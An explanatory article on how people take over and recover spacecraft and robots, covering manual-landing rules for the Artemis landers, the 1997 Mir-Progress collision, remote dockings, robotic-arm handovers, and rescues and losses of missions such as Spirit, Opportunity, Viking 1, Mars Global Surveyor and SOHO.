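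## Taking over through a live link

DART's controllers could see that the spacecraft was wasting fuel, but they had no command to make it retreat. Operators with a working link to a machine that responds within seconds can stop it, steer it, or hand it back to its software partway through a job. They can also cause an accident if they take over a moving machine without knowing its distance or speed.

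### NASA's rules on manual control

NASA's technical standard for spacecraft that carry people, NASA-STD-8719.29, requires that a crew be able to "manually control the flight path and attitude of their spacecraft". (Attitude is the direction a spacecraft points.) The only exception is the climb through Earth's atmosphere, when structural and heating limits can cancel out any benefit of steering by hand. Another NASA directive, NPR 8705.2, determines which missions must follow the standard.

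The 2008 version of that directive also required that crews be able to override high-level automation, such as an automatic abort, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. That exception matters because a vehicle that is safe under either its software or a pilot can still crash during the switch.

NASA also requires a crewed spacecraft to be able to keep its crew alive without action by them or mission control, in case the astronauts are incapacitated or the radio fails. Designers therefore can't rely on manual controls to make up for weak automation.

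NASA-STD-3001, NASA's standard on designing for human users, limits how far the display may lag when someone is piloting a spacecraft or watching time-critical automation. For ordinary computer work, NASA notes that a response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous and one within a second doesn't interrupt the user's thinking. Piloting has a separate limit because a delayed image leads pilots to overcorrect.

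### The dispute over the Artemis landers

NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the company's Moon lander, a version of its Starship vehicle, gives astronauts enough control during the descent. In March 2026, NASA's inspector general, who audits the agency, reported that the risk was growing. Engineers settle a vehicle's detailed design at the critical design review. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) quotes his office's warning that if the two sides haven't agreed by then, automation may become the only way to land, or SpaceX may have to make late and expensive changes. The auditors thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask NASA to waive the requirement for astronaut control.

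NASA's case begins with Apollo, because astronauts used manual control to complete every landing. On Apollo 11, Neil Armstrong flew past a field of boulders that the automatic system was heading for. He set the lander's tilt and rate of descent, and the computer worked the engine and thrusters to match. Manual control of a modern lander could be similar, with the crew choosing a new landing point and software keeping the lander balanced.

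In June 2024, several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner as it approached the space station. Its commander, Butch Wilmore, steered by hand while controllers on the ground worked to restore them. ArcaMax reports that the auditors called manual control "part of an essential crew survival strategy" for lunar missions.

The landing site strengthens this argument. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026) describes slopes of up to 20 degrees near the lunar south pole, but NASA requires the landers to tolerate only eight degrees. Starship, at about 52 metres tall, could tip over on a slope. If the software picked a bad spot, a crew without manual control could not choose another.

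*NASA and SpaceX remain at odds over Starship's manual lunar landing controls* (2026) reports that the auditors noted SpaceX's stated commitment to meeting the requirement, so the dispute is over what counts as meeting it. Lega Nerd's *La NASA e SpaceX litigano sui controlli manuali di Starship* (2026) describes SpaceX as wanting to rely almost entirely on autonomous guidance. The company has a precedent in its Crew Dragon capsule, for which NASA waived the manual-control requirement, though Dragon's crews can still steer through a touchscreen.

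In Rambler's *У NASA и SpaceX возникли разногласия по управлению лунным модулем*, Yuri Semenov, chief designer of the Soviet shuttle Buran, recalls cosmonauts complaining to the Communist Party's Central Committee because they wanted to fly Buran by hand. He thought a person should intervene only when the automation can't handle the situation. On its only flight, in November 1988, Buran landed itself three metres from the runway's centre line in gusts of up to 20 metres per second.

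Buran succeeded, but it landed on a prepared runway. Dragon is also a weak precedent, because SpaceX flew a cargo version for years before it carried people. The Moon lander will have nothing like that record. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reports that NASA requires only one uncrewed landing test. With so little flight experience, NASA is right to insist on a manual option, even if automation turns out to handle most landings better than a crew would.

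The option will help only if astronauts can see the ground well enough to choose a better spot. Starship's crew will sit near the top of a vehicle as tall as a 14-storey building, so they will depend heavily on cameras and displays. Low sunlight near the pole will also make slopes and rocks harder to judge.

In October 2026, NASA announced updated contracts with SpaceX and Blue Origin, which is building the other lander, but did not say it had settled the dispute. SpaceX will add two demonstrations of its crew cabin, and Blue Origin will add tests with people operating the controls. In March, Blue Origin still hadn't made its main decisions about manual control. NASA plans a landing in 2028 and will choose the company whose lander is ready.

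### How a cargo ship hit Mir

People can also take over a spacecraft from outside it. Russia's uncrewed Progress cargo ships normally dock automatically, using a radar system called Kurs that measures their distance and speed relative to the station. The backup is a remote-control system called TORU. A cosmonaut on the station watches video from a camera on the Progress and steers the ship by radio with two hand controllers.

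In 1997, Russia wanted to use TORU more often on its space station Mir. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* explains that Russia could no longer afford the Kurs equipment, which was made in Ukraine. The first test that year was in March. Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliev, lost the camera picture during the approach, and the Progress passed a little over 200 metres from the station. Engineers suspected that the Kurs radar had interfered with the picture, so they left the radar off for the next attempt, which meant the crew had no automatic measurements of distance and speed.

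The second test took place on June 25, with a ship called Progress M-34.

1. Tsibliev fired the ship's engines to send it toward Mir from several kilometres away. It approached from above, so its camera looked down on the station with Earth behind it.
2. He struggled to find Mir on the screen. In NASA's *Progress collision*, he recalls that the station "looked very similar to the clouds below it".
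3. His crewmates, Aleksandr Lazutkin and Michael Foale, searched for the ship through the windows. They had a hand-held laser rangefinder, but they couldn't measure the distance to a ship they couldn't see.
4. When Lazutkin finally saw it, the Progress was close and moving fast. Tsibliev was already braking, but too late.
5. The ship struck a solar panel and then the hull of Spektr, one of Mir's modules, at about three metres per second. Air began to leak out.
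6. Lazutkin and Foale cut the cables that ran through Spektr's hatch and sealed off the module. Mir kept its air but, according to SpaceNews, lost about half of its power.

Without radar, Tsibliev had to judge distance from the station's size on his screen, and speed from how quickly it grew. This works badly from far away. At three metres per second, a ship 1,000 metres away covers 30 metres in ten seconds, and the station looks only about 3% larger. From 100 metres away, the same movement makes it look more than 40% larger. By the time an operator can easily see that the ship is moving too fast, it may be too close to stop.

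Suppose a ship's thrusters can slow it by 0.05 metres per second every second (an illustrative figure, not a measurement from M-34). At three metres per second, it would need roughly 60 seconds and 90 metres to stop. If it were 10% heavier than its operator believed, it would need roughly 66 seconds and 99 metres. After the collision, engineers tested the Progress to find its real mass and how that mass was distributed.

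Tsibliev had last practised on a TORU simulator about four months earlier, before his launch, and Mir had no simulator on board. Still, he had a reputation as one of the best TORU operators, and in February he had docked his own Soyuz spacecraft with Mir by hand after its automatic approach went slightly off line (according to Spacefacts' *Resident Crews of the Mir*). In June he had to guide another ship across kilometres using a poor video picture, whereas in the Soyuz he had been inside the vehicle he was steering and had taken over with only metres to go.

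Russian officials initially put much of the blame on the crew, but by September the engineers' account had become less one-sided. In *Valery Ryumin's comments at the STS-86 FRR Flight Readiness Review*, Ryumin (1997) spoke for Energia, the company responsible for Mir. He conceded that good results before the test had apparently not been enough, and that his colleagues had since added constraints that would at least have guaranteed safety. A government committee had not yet finished its own review.

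That admission points to the main failure, which was approving a fast approach without range data or a fixed point at which the crew had to call it off. More practice might have helped Tsibliev notice the problem sooner, but it wouldn't have made Mir any easier to see against the clouds.

### Manual docking in 2026

TORU is still the backup on the International Space Station, and crews have safely docked several ships with it. Zak describes the most recent case in *Progress MS-33 to re-supply the ISS*. Progress MS-33 reached orbit on March 22, 2026, but one of its two Kurs antennas failed to open. Two days later the ship approached the station automatically and stopped 180 metres away. Mission control then gave the station's commander, Sergey Kud-Sverchkov, permission to take over, and he docked it by hand.

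The ISS commander had known in advance that he would have to dock the Progress manually. In Nezavisimaya Gazeta's *Командир МКС рассказал, как прошла ручная стыковка корабля «Прогресс» со станцией* (2026), he says the ship responded precisely to the controls, almost exactly as the simulator had, and that he was a little nervous only at the beginning.

Conditions were much better than on Mir. Kud-Sverchkov took control of a ship that had already stopped at a known distance, and he had time to check the picture and try the controls. Tsibliev had to control the whole approach, including the long stretch where speed was hardest to judge.

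Training now covers failures as well as normal dockings. According to Rambler's *Космонавты миссии Crew-13 отработали ручную стыковку «Прогресса» с МКС* (2026), cosmonaut Sergey Teteryatnikov and his backup each flew four simulated dockings as an exam on August 13, 2026. They approached different ports, in sunlight and in shadow, while instructors introduced faults that the cosmonauts had to identify aloud and correct. Teteryatnikov also concentrated on giving clear, timely reports to the ground. Crews can also practise with TORU on the station, which shortens the time between training and use.

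The backup equipment can itself cause trouble. In July 2010, TORU's television transmitter interfered with its own command link as Progress M-06M approached the station. The loss of the link triggered a command to cancel the approach, and the ship flew past about three kilometres away. Because the software responded safely when the crew lost control, the failure only delayed the docking, which the ship completed automatically two days later.

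### A ship the crew could send away

Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), which flew to the station five times between 2008 and 2014, gave the crew less control. It had no equivalent of TORU, so they could not steer it by hand. Astronauts watched the approach on a screen and could order the ATV to hold its position, retreat or leave. In an emergency, they could press a red button that made it brake and back away.

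The emergency manoeuvre used different computers and thrusters from those that normally guided the ship, so the button would still have worked if the main navigation system had failed without anyone understanding why. DART's collision-avoidance system lacked this independence.

To press the button that sent the ship away, a crew member only had to recognise that the approach looked wrong, whereas docking by hand meant knowing the ship's distance, speed, direction and tilt, and correcting all of them together. Before the first ATV docked in April 2008, controllers and the crew rehearsed its retreat and escape commands near the station, so they knew that the real vehicle would respond.

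The ATV also moved slowly enough to give people time to react. It made contact at about seven centimetres per second, so the last ten metres took more than two minutes. At the speed of the Mir collision, that distance would take just over three seconds.

The station crew could abort an ATV's approach but couldn't steer it, so an ATV with a broken docking system couldn't have delivered its cargo. Kud-Sverchkov saved the Progress MS-33 delivery because he had full control of the spacecraft. Having both an abort button and hand controllers, as a Progress does, is best if the crew keeps up its training. Without that training, an abort button is safer than hand controllers.

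### Passing the station's arm between crew and ground

Other cargo ships stop about ten metres from the station instead of docking, and an astronaut catches them with Canadarm2, the station's large robotic arm. Jonny Kim caught a Cygnus this way in September 2025. Control of the arm normally changes hands twice during such a delivery.

1. Controllers on the ground move the arm into position before the ship arrives.
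2. An astronaut takes over at one of the station's two robotics workstations, and a second crew member watches the ship's data.
3. The ship stops at the capture point and switches off its thrusters, so that it won't push against the arm. The astronaut moves the arm's hand over a metal pin on the ship and closes the snares.
4. Once the arm has a firm hold and everything is still, ground controllers take it back. They move the ship to its port using prepared motions.

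This division fits the link delay. Catching a free-floating ship requires continuous corrections, which the crew can make without delay. The move to the port is slow and predictable, so people on the ground can plan each step and check it before starting the next.

The astronaut can stop the arm by releasing the hand controllers, which ends the commanded movement, or by using a switch that halts the arm and applies its joint brakes. Ground controllers can stop it by sending a command. The arm's computers also halt it if they detect a fault, such as a joint that isn't moving as commanded.

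A stop from the ground takes longer, so the arm's speed matters more. Unloaded, the arm can move its tip at up to 37 centimetres per second, so the tip would travel 3.7 metres during a ten-second delay. With a heavy load, it may be limited to about two centimetres per second, or 20 centimetres in the same time. Ground teams can therefore work safely if they move the arm slowly and leave more clearance than the distance it could travel before stopping.

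The ship needs its own safeguards during the approach. If it drifts out of position before capture, the astronaut shouldn't chase it with the arm. From a separate panel, the crew can command the ship to hold, retreat or abort, and ground controllers can send the same commands.

### Astronauts commanding robots on the ground

Future crews may orbit the Moon or Mars while robots work below, and could respond to a problem within seconds. Space agencies have tested this by having astronauts on the space station command robots on Earth. The station is only about 400 kilometres above the ground, but the signal passes through relay satellites about 36,000 kilometres up, so the round trip takes at least roughly half a second.

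| Experiment | Operators | Robots | Round-trip delay | Main form of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface Telerobotics, 2013 | Three astronauts, in separate sessions | One K10 rover in California | About 0.5 to 0.75 seconds | Prepared task sequences |
| ANALOG-1, 2019 | One astronaut, advised by scientists | One rover with arms in the Netherlands | About 0.85 seconds | Direct driving, and an arm with a sense of touch |
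| Surface Avatar, 2025 session | One astronaut | Four robots in Germany | Similar to ANALOG-1 | A choice between task commands and direct control |

NASA's Surface Telerobotics experiment simulated a crew beyond the far side of the Moon using a rover to set up a radio telescope. In June 2013, Chris Cassidy surveyed the site with the K10 rover. In July, Luca Parmitano used it to lay out strips of plastic film that stood in for the antenna, and in August Karen Nyberg inspected the result. Each had only brief training just before the session.

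The astronauts sent K10 a sequence of tasks and watched a three-dimensional display of its position and planned path. The rover detected hazards and stopped by itself. If something interrupted the sequence, the astronaut could resume it, change the plan or command individual movements. Most of the work needed no joystick, and the operators reported a light workload. NASA's researchers concluded that supervisory control suited busy crews well. The three astronauts completed the whole job with very little practice, but a test with so few operators and a prepared outdoor site doesn't establish how often a crew would have to intervene on the Moon.

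The European Space Agency's ANALOG-1 tested a more direct form of control. In November 2019, Parmitano drove a rover around a hall laid out to look like the Moon and picked up rocks while geologists in Cologne advised him. He steered the rover with a joystick and moved its arm with a hand device that pushed back when the gripper touched something, so he could feel the contact and the weight of the rock.

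A delayed sense of touch can make a robotic arm unstable. The operator pushes against a rock, feels nothing for almost a second, and pushes harder. When the force arrives, it throws the operator's hand back, and the robotic arm jerks away. ANALOG-1's software tracked the energy passing through the system in each direction. Whenever the delay would have added energy that neither the operator nor the rock had supplied, the software increased the resistance to movement until the extra energy was gone.

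Parmitano collected his samples at a delay of 0.85 seconds, more than 30 times Fong and colleagues' 25-millisecond limit for direct control with touch. A 25-millisecond delay lets an operator work as if the robot were in the same room, while a 0.85-second delay makes the arm feel slower and heavier. ANALOG-1 shows that touch feedback at the longer delay is still good enough for handling rocks, at least for one well-trained astronaut.

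Surface Avatar, a joint project of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and ESA, put both kinds of control on one workstation. In July 2025, Jonny Kim commanded four robots in a simulated Martian landscape near Munich: a wheeled humanoid called Rollin' Justin, ESA's Interact rover, and two four-legged robots, Bert and Spot. The robots retrieved sample containers and explored rough ground.

An astronaut can't steer four robots at once, so most of them have to work from task commands such as "pick up this tube". The screen offers only the commands a robot can carry out in its current position, which prevents many mistakes and means the operator doesn't have to remember what each machine can do. If a robot doesn't recognise an object or its planned grasp fails, the operator selects that robot and drives it with a joystick or moves its arm with a hand device like the one Parmitano used. After fixing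 the problem, the operator returns to task commands.

When the astronaut hands back control, the robot's software has to scan the scene again before it offers new tasks, because the robot and nearby objects may have ended up in places the software didn't plan for. Otherwise, the robot may reach for a tube that the astronaut has already moved. These sessions were demonstrations with engineers close to the robots. They are good evidence that one person can move between levels of control, but weak evidence about what happens when two robots need help at once.

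### A procedure for changing control

No single agency procedure covers all these machines, but their histories suggest a workable order for taking over.

1. **Agree who has control.** One person steers, and everyone else knows who it is. For Progress MS-33, mission control gave explicit permission, and the cosmonaut reported what he was doing. Other people may still have the right to stop the machine, but they shouldn't send competing movements.

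2. **Bring the machine to a known state.** If possible, it should be motionless, at a measured distance, with enough power and fuel to wait. A cargo ship at a holding point and an arm with its brakes on both meet this condition. A ship already closing at three metres per second doesn't.

3. **Check the link in both directions.** The operator needs a current picture, a separate measurement of distance and speed, and confirmation that commands arrive. The crew and ground also have to know what the machine will do if the link fails.

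4. **Announce the change and make a small test movement.** The display should show which mode is active. A brief command then proves that the machine obeys the new operator and moves in the expected direction.

5. **Hand it back just as carefully.** The operator stops the machine, reports anything that has changed, and lets the software update its record of the scene before it resumes.

Before the first step, the team also has to decide when it will abandon the attempt. In the braking example, a ship moving at three metres per second needed 90 metres to stop. If the operator takes another 20 seconds to understand the problem and choose a response, the ship travels a further 60 metres. The operator therefore has to start responding at least 150 metres away, and more if the ship is heavier or the link is slow. At one metre per second, the total distance would be 30 metres.

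Aborting is better when the operator doesn't know the distance or speed, when the picture is unclear, or when the machine has passed that line. Steering makes sense if the operator can see what is wrong and has time to check the effect of a correction. The case for steering is stronger when a retreat would waste the only chance to deliver something, but a crew should weigh how much the delivery matters beforehand, because that is hard to judge fairly with a ship approaching.

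An abort must leave the machine in a safe state. A cargo ship can back away into open space, and a robotic arm can stop moving. A crew close to the lunar surface has to fire the engines and climb back to orbit. SpacePolicyOnline reports that Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety panel, warned in October 2026 that abort options will be more limited at the south pole than they were for Apollo. If the lander can't climb away in time, the crew's best choice may be to steer to safer ground.

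## Recovering a distant robot by command

When a spacecraft stops answering, its controllers can only send a command, look for a sign of its effect and choose the next one. Teams have used this method to rescue spacecraft that looked lost. Others have lost working spacecraft by sending a wrong command, so intervention from Earth doesn't always make a mission safer.

### A recovery in six steps

These steps follow what recovery teams have done in practice. They don't come from a published standard.

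1. **Stop further action.** Cancel whatever the machine would do next. A rover that is digging itself into sand goes deeper with every drive.
2. **Secure power and contact.** Without them, no later step is possible.
3. **Reconstruct what happened.** Telemetry helps, but so does the exact time at which a signal appeared or failed to appear.
4. **Reproduce it on a testbed.** If a duplicate on Earth fails in the same way, the explanation is probably right, and engineers can try the cure there first.
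5. **Send the smallest reversible step.** A wrong guess should leave the machine no worse off.
6. **Read the result before sending the next command.**

The early steps compete with each other. Diagnosis takes time, and a battery may be draining while it goes on.

### Spirit's memory fault

On January 21, 2004, NASA's rover Spirit had been on Mars for 18 sols when its signal cut out 14 minutes before the scheduled end of a session. According to Reeves and Neilson's *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, the team first blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia.

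The operators tested the link with beeps, short radio signals that carry no data. Early that afternoon on Mars, they commanded a beep and received one, which showed that Spirit could still carry out commands. But it then missed a communication session through its steerable main antenna and another through a separate radio that transmits to an orbiter. A badly pointed main antenna couldn't explain both failures, because the second session didn't use it.

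On sol 19, an orbiter picked up two minutes and 20 seconds of filler code with no data. Later that sol, Spirit answered a command sent at about eight bits per second, the rate its fault protection sets after a major fault. Something new had gone wrong, but the team didn't know what.

Readable telemetry arrived on sol 20 and showed that the computer had restarted many times. After each severe error, the software waited before restarting, first for 15 minutes, then for another 15, then for an hour, before repeating the pattern. Its designers had included these pauses to give people time to step in. A 30-minute session fits only inside the hour-long pause, so one that began at a random moment in the 90-minute cycle would have about a one-in-three chance of finishing. This helps explain why contact was erratic.

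The telemetry also showed warm electronics and a low battery, so the rover had probably stayed awake all night. The team ordered it to shut down and, 50 minutes later, commanded a beep. The rover sent the beep, which it wouldn't have done if it had shut down. The operators then had the orbiters' beacons switched off overnight so that Spirit's radio wouldn't waste power replying to them.

Spirit's computer loaded alternate copies of its software when it restarted, so one damaged copy was unlikely to have caused the fault. The rover had also sent only live data and none of the recordings in its flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. The engineers therefore suspected the flash memory or the software that used it.

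On the morning of sol 21, operators repeatedly sent a command for the rover to start in "crippled mode", without the flash file system. The rover's hardware handles this command directly, so it could work even while the main software kept failing. In this mode, the software sets up a small, empty file system in ordinary working memory instead.

Spirit's battery had run so low overnight that a protective circuit had disconnected it, and the rover had woken only when sunlight reached its panels. At 12:20 the team ordered a 24-hour shutdown. Half an hour later it commanded the rover to send a beep and heard nothing, a sign that the shutdown had worked. Spirit's twin, Opportunity, was due to land within 12 hours.

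Crippled mode lasted only until the power went off, so the operators had to order it again each morning. That was a nuisance, but it made the command a good first step, because the effects of a wrong guess would have disappeared overnight.

The cause was commercial file-handling software that kept a record in working memory of every file it had deleted, so deleting files freed none of that memory. Two wrong settings made this dangerous. One let the file software take all the spare memory, and the other froze any program that asked for more when none was left. A monitoring program detected the frozen program and restarted the computer, which loaded the same oversized file records and failed again. Beeps had worked on the first day because they didn't create a new file.

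On sol 27, the team deleted directories left over from the flight to Mars, which freed the memory, and the rover started normally. Some files were damaged, so the engineers decided to erase the flash memory completely. They copied the flight software into working memory as a backup, then erased the flash in small pieces on sol 32. After each piece, the rover checked both stored copies of its software and would have stopped at the first error. Normal science resumed on sol 33.

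The testbeds were more useful for the repair than for the diagnosis. On the first day, engineers ran that day's commands on their best testbeds and found nothing wrong. In rehearsals before landing, the testbeds had held fewer files than the real rover, and a rehearsal would probably have had to last more than 11 sols to expose the fault. Data from one rehearsal did show free memory falling, but nobody had analysed them. During the repair, engineers checked commands on the testbeds before transmitting them.

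Reeves and Neilson write that NASA might well have lost Spirit without crippled mode, an idea from the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission. The team later changed the software to enter this mode automatically after repeated restarts. Capping the file software's memory would have been the correct repair, but the team decided against it because the change might have exposed other faults and required long testing. Instead, operators watched the free memory and agreed to stop all activities if it fell to 800 kilobytes.

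Curiosity had a similar problem six months after landing, when errors in its flash memory kept its main computer from turning off while the batteries recharged. *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly* describes how controllers switched the rover to its backup computer. This restored control but left Curiosity without a dependable spare just before solar conjunction.

### Opportunity in the Purgatory ripple

On April 26, 2005, Opportunity was about 40 metres into a planned 90-metre drive when its wheels sank into a sand ripple roughly 30 centimetres high, which the team named Purgatory. The rover wasn't using visual odometry to check its progress, so its wheels kept turning for the rest of the planned distance and buried themselves.

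The team stopped driving Opportunity. Engineers at JPL mixed sand and fine powders until a test rover got stuck in much the same way, then used that rover to compare ways of getting out. They had time for this because Opportunity was upright, in contact and getting enough sunlight, and it would not sink further while its wheels were still.

From May 13 to June 4, the rover made a series of short drives, and planners checked the results as they went. Its wheels turned far enough to cover 192 metres on firm ground before it had moved one metre, a slip of about 99.5%. This was far above the 90% limit that Perseverance's planners later tried on their sand ripple. A fault monitor would normally treat such a drive as a failure, but people accepted it because each small movement was measurable and in the right direction.

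Opportunity came free 39 days after it got stuck. Its planners then added regular slip checks to drives across similar ground, so the wheels couldn't again spin unnoticed for 50 metres.

### Spirit at Troy

Spirit was in worse condition when it got stuck four years later. One of its front wheels had failed in 2006, so it drove backwards, dragging the dead wheel. In late April 2009, its wheels broke through a thin crust into soft sand at a place the team called Troy.

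The operators used the same method. They stopped driving in early May, took pictures of the wheels and the underside, and spent months testing escape manoeuvres with duplicate rovers in a box of powdery soil. The first attempt on Mars, on November 17, ended within a second because the rover's tilt passed a deliberately tight limit. Two days later the wheels turned enough to drive several metres on firm ground, but the rover moved about a centimetre and sank slightly.

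Then a rear wheel stalled and never recovered, which left Spirit with four working wheels out of six. Spirit made its best progress so far in the drives of January 2010, but winter was approaching and the solar panels would soon supply too little power for driving. On January 26, NASA announced that the rover would stay where it was. It last communicated on March 22, 2010, and NASA stopped trying to reach it in May 2011.

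Careful driving couldn't make up for the failed wheels, and the approaching winter limited how many moves the team could try. The team first tried to free the rover more than six months after normal driving ended, and had only about ten weeks of extraction drives after that. Starting earlier would have allowed more attempts with five working wheels but might also have buried the rover sooner, so the long tests weren't clearly a mistake. They were probably less useful than the tests for Purgatory, because tests with an intact duplicate in test soil couldn't predict when another old motor would fail.

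### Two commands sent to the wrong address

Viking Lander 1 had spent more than six years on Mars when engineers decided to change how it charged its ageing batteries. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) reports that a ground station sent the new instructions on November 19, 1982. The instructions overwrote the part of the lander's memory that held the pointing directions for its main antenna. The expected reply never came, and the project declared an emergency the next day.

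The team first suspected a switch that cuts power when the voltage falls too low, but by November 26 it had discovered the overwritten memory. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through the main antenna, so the mistake had blocked commands as well as telemetry. Ten months earlier, engineers had loaded a program to make the lander transmit automatically if it received no commands for about two months. The program protected against a failed receiver, but it couldn't restore contact while the antenna pointed away from Earth.

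The attempt to recover Viking Lander 1 was slow and had its own errors. Staff had to load commands by hand, at two minutes each and no more than 24 at a time. Three transmissions in early December were useless because the operators had left out a required 256-bit opening pattern. By February, new software could send 30 commands every 20 minutes, but the lander stayed silent. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced in April that engineers probably couldn't restore contact. Mission planners had expected the lander to work until 1994.

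Nobody checked whether the new instructions would overwrite something the lander needed. AMSAT, an amateur satellite organisation, reports that the lander tested the instructions for errors and found none before controllers told it to use them. Such a test shows that a message has arrived intact, but not that it will be written to the right place in memory. AMSAT suggests that earlier software changes didn't match the records on Earth, which is plausible but second-hand. Mudgway's official report establishes that memory was overwritten, but not who should have caught the mistake.

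NASA repeated much of this mistake 24 years later with Mars Global Surveyor, an orbiter that had worked for ten years. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) traces the loss to an unnecessary correction. In September 2005, operators updated an antenna angle in two redundant control systems but entered it with slightly different precision in each. The difference was too small to matter, but in June 2006 they tried to make the two values match and wrote the correction to the wrong memory addresses.

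That removed the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna direction the orbiter would use in an emergency. This had no visible effect for five months. On November 2, 2006, a routine command to move the panels triggered the failures that followed.

1. One panel turned until it hit its mechanical stop, and the fault protection software treated it as stuck.
2. The software put the orbiter into an emergency orientation that exposed one of its batteries to direct sunlight.
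3. The battery overheated. The software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it.
4. The other battery couldn't carry the full load. Both were flat within about 12 hours.
5. The antenna pointed away from Earth throughout, so controllers couldn't see the problem or receive a reply.

The controllers had one 13-minute contact after the panel jammed. The telemetry from that contact contained many alarms but no sign of immediate danger. About two hours later, the signal was gone.

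NASA's review board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that these were not enough to catch the mistake. It also criticised the fault protection for putting the orbiter in an orientation that was unsafe for the battery. The board found no direct evidence that staff cuts had caused the loss, although it thought such cuts could increase risk. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007) lists ten key recommendations from the board. A full reading of the orbiter's memory had revealed the original mismatch, so another one after the June correction would probably have exposed the error with months left to fix it.

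A mistake in an earlier command can also defeat a rescue. In 2016, Japan's Hitomi X-ray telescope was spinning out of control when its thrusters fired to slow it down. jatan.space's *A brief history of space missions lost to human errors* reports that a wrong command, uploaded earlier, made the thrusters speed up the spin instead, and the satellite broke apart.

### One missing character on Phobos 1

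Controllers sent a software upload to the Soviet probe Phobos 1 on August 29, 1988, while it was on its way to Mars. The Space Review reports that a one-character error switched off the probe's orientation control system, which engineers would do only in ground tests. The test function was still in the flight software, and the probe had no safeguard to reject the command.

Phobos 1 could no longer keep its solar panels facing the Sun, and its batteries ran down. Controllers found out four days later, on September 2, when the probe missed a scheduled session. The Los Angeles Times article *Solar Study Plan Hindered as Soviet Spacecraft Phobos 1 Loses Contact* reported that the antenna no longer pointed at Earth either, so the probe was unlikely to receive a correction.

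Press reports and later histories agree that the cause was a faulty command. These sources are weaker evidence than an official inquiry's findings, especially about which checks people on the ground had skipped. But whoever made the error, the probe was badly protected if one wrong character could make it shut down its own steering.

### How operators overrode SOHO's protection

SOHO, a European and American solar observatory, is the clearest case of people turning a manageable problem into an emergency. The NASA/ESA inquiry (1998) concluded that there had been "no anomalies on-board" the spacecraft.

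SOHO used three gyroscopes to measure roll, its rotation around the line to the Sun. Gyro A guided the thrusters in the spacecraft's emergency mode, Gyro B detected excessive rotation, and Gyro C served the main computer. To make Gyro A last longer, engineers had changed a command sequence to switch it off after calibration. The person who made the change left out the instruction that let SOHO restart the gyro in an emergency.

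The sequence of events began on the evening of June 24, 1998, US Eastern time.

1. Another faulty command sequence left Gyro B on a setting that multiplied its readings by 20. At 7:16 p.m., these false readings put SOHO into emergency mode.
2. The operators corrected Gyro B but didn't notice that Gyro A was off. They began the recovery after about two hours.
3. The computer started using Gyro A at 10:20 p.m. It corrected the gyro's zero reading for a drift that a stopped gyro doesn't have, and so calculated a slow roll that wasn't happening. After about 15 minutes, the thrusters fired to cancel it and made SOHO really spin.
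4. Gyro B correctly detected the spin, and at 10:35 p.m. SOHO entered emergency mode again.
5. Gyro A still read zero, and Gyro B didn't. The operators decided that Gyro B was faulty and switched it off at 11:53 p.m.
6. Soon after midnight the thrusters started to increase the spin again, with nothing left to detect it. SOHO lost control of its orientation, and its telemetry stopped at 12:43 a.m.

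Based on the drift value in the official timeline, the imaginary roll would have given the computer an error of only about 0.15 degrees in 15 minutes.

SOHO's designers had built its emergency mode to keep the spacecraft safe for at least 48 hours, but the operators started the first recovery after about two hours and the second after 46 minutes. Three months earlier, a similar shortcut had sent SOHO back into emergency mode without lasting damage, and the investigators thought this had given the team false confidence.

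The operators had several chances to find the mistake:

- Their instructions told them to confirm that Gyro A was spinning before they began a recovery.
- SOHO had stored its last three sets of telemetry from before the emergency, which would have shown that the gyro was off. The control room they were using couldn't display these conveniently, a fault that someone had reported in 1994.
- The rules required a formal review before anyone declared an important component faulty. Nobody called one.
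- No independent engineer had reviewed the changed command sequence.
- A NASA simulation had shown problems with the week's plan, and engineers were still investigating these while the plan was running.

The NASA/ESA inquiry found that checking Gyro A at any time in those five hours would have prevented the accident. It also blamed a crowded schedule, too few staff and the lack of a manager whose main concern was the spacecraft's safety. After the first emergency, one of the few experts present had to break off to help with a scientific instrument.

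If the operators had left SOHO alone that evening, it would probably have been fine. It was facing the Sun and had enough power, and they had two days to find out what had gone wrong. They hurried because they wanted to get back to scientific work.

### What separates the rescues from the losses

The table compares what people had to work with. The last column covers the recovery commands in the rescues and the damaging commands in the losses.

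| Case | Time available | What people could see | Checks on the commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit's memory, 2004 | About three sols before the battery ran down | Almost nothing for two sols, then a record of restarts | An anomaly team from the first day, and testbed trials during the repair |
| Purgatory, 2005 | Weeks | Pictures and full telemetry | Tests in sand |
| Troy, 2009–2010 | Months, until winter | Pictures and full telemetry | Months of tests in soft soil |
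| Viking 1, 1982 | None before contact was lost | Nothing | A test for transmission errors, according to AMSAT |
| Phobos 1, 1988 | Four days at most | Nothing | No safeguard on board |
| SOHO, 1998 | At least 48 hours in emergency mode | Enough, but nobody looked at the stored records | Instructions ignored and formal review skipped |
| Mars Global Surveyor, 2006 | Five months, then about 12 hours | Nothing unusual, then misleading alarms | Normal procedures, which were too weak |

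The two groups don't differ consistently in how much time operators had. SOHO's operators had two days but used a few hours, and the Mars Global Surveyor team had five months but didn't know it needed them. At Troy, the team used its time carefully and still failed to free the rover.

Better telemetry doesn't explain the difference between Spirit and SOHO either, because Spirit's team had much less information in the first two days than SOHO's did. But Spirit's team designed small tests whose results would rule something out, such as commanding a beep after a shutdown. When two of SOHO's gyros disagreed, its operators switched off the correct one, though they could have first compared both with the thruster firings and the Sun sensor.

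The case for independent review is stronger. An outsider reading SOHO's new command sequence might have asked how Gyro A would restart, and someone checking memory addresses might have saved Mars Global Surveyor. But most of Spirit's rescuers knew the rover well and were working fast, so outside review can't have been essential to every recovery. It seems more useful for routine changes, when nobody expects trouble, than in the first hours of an emergency.

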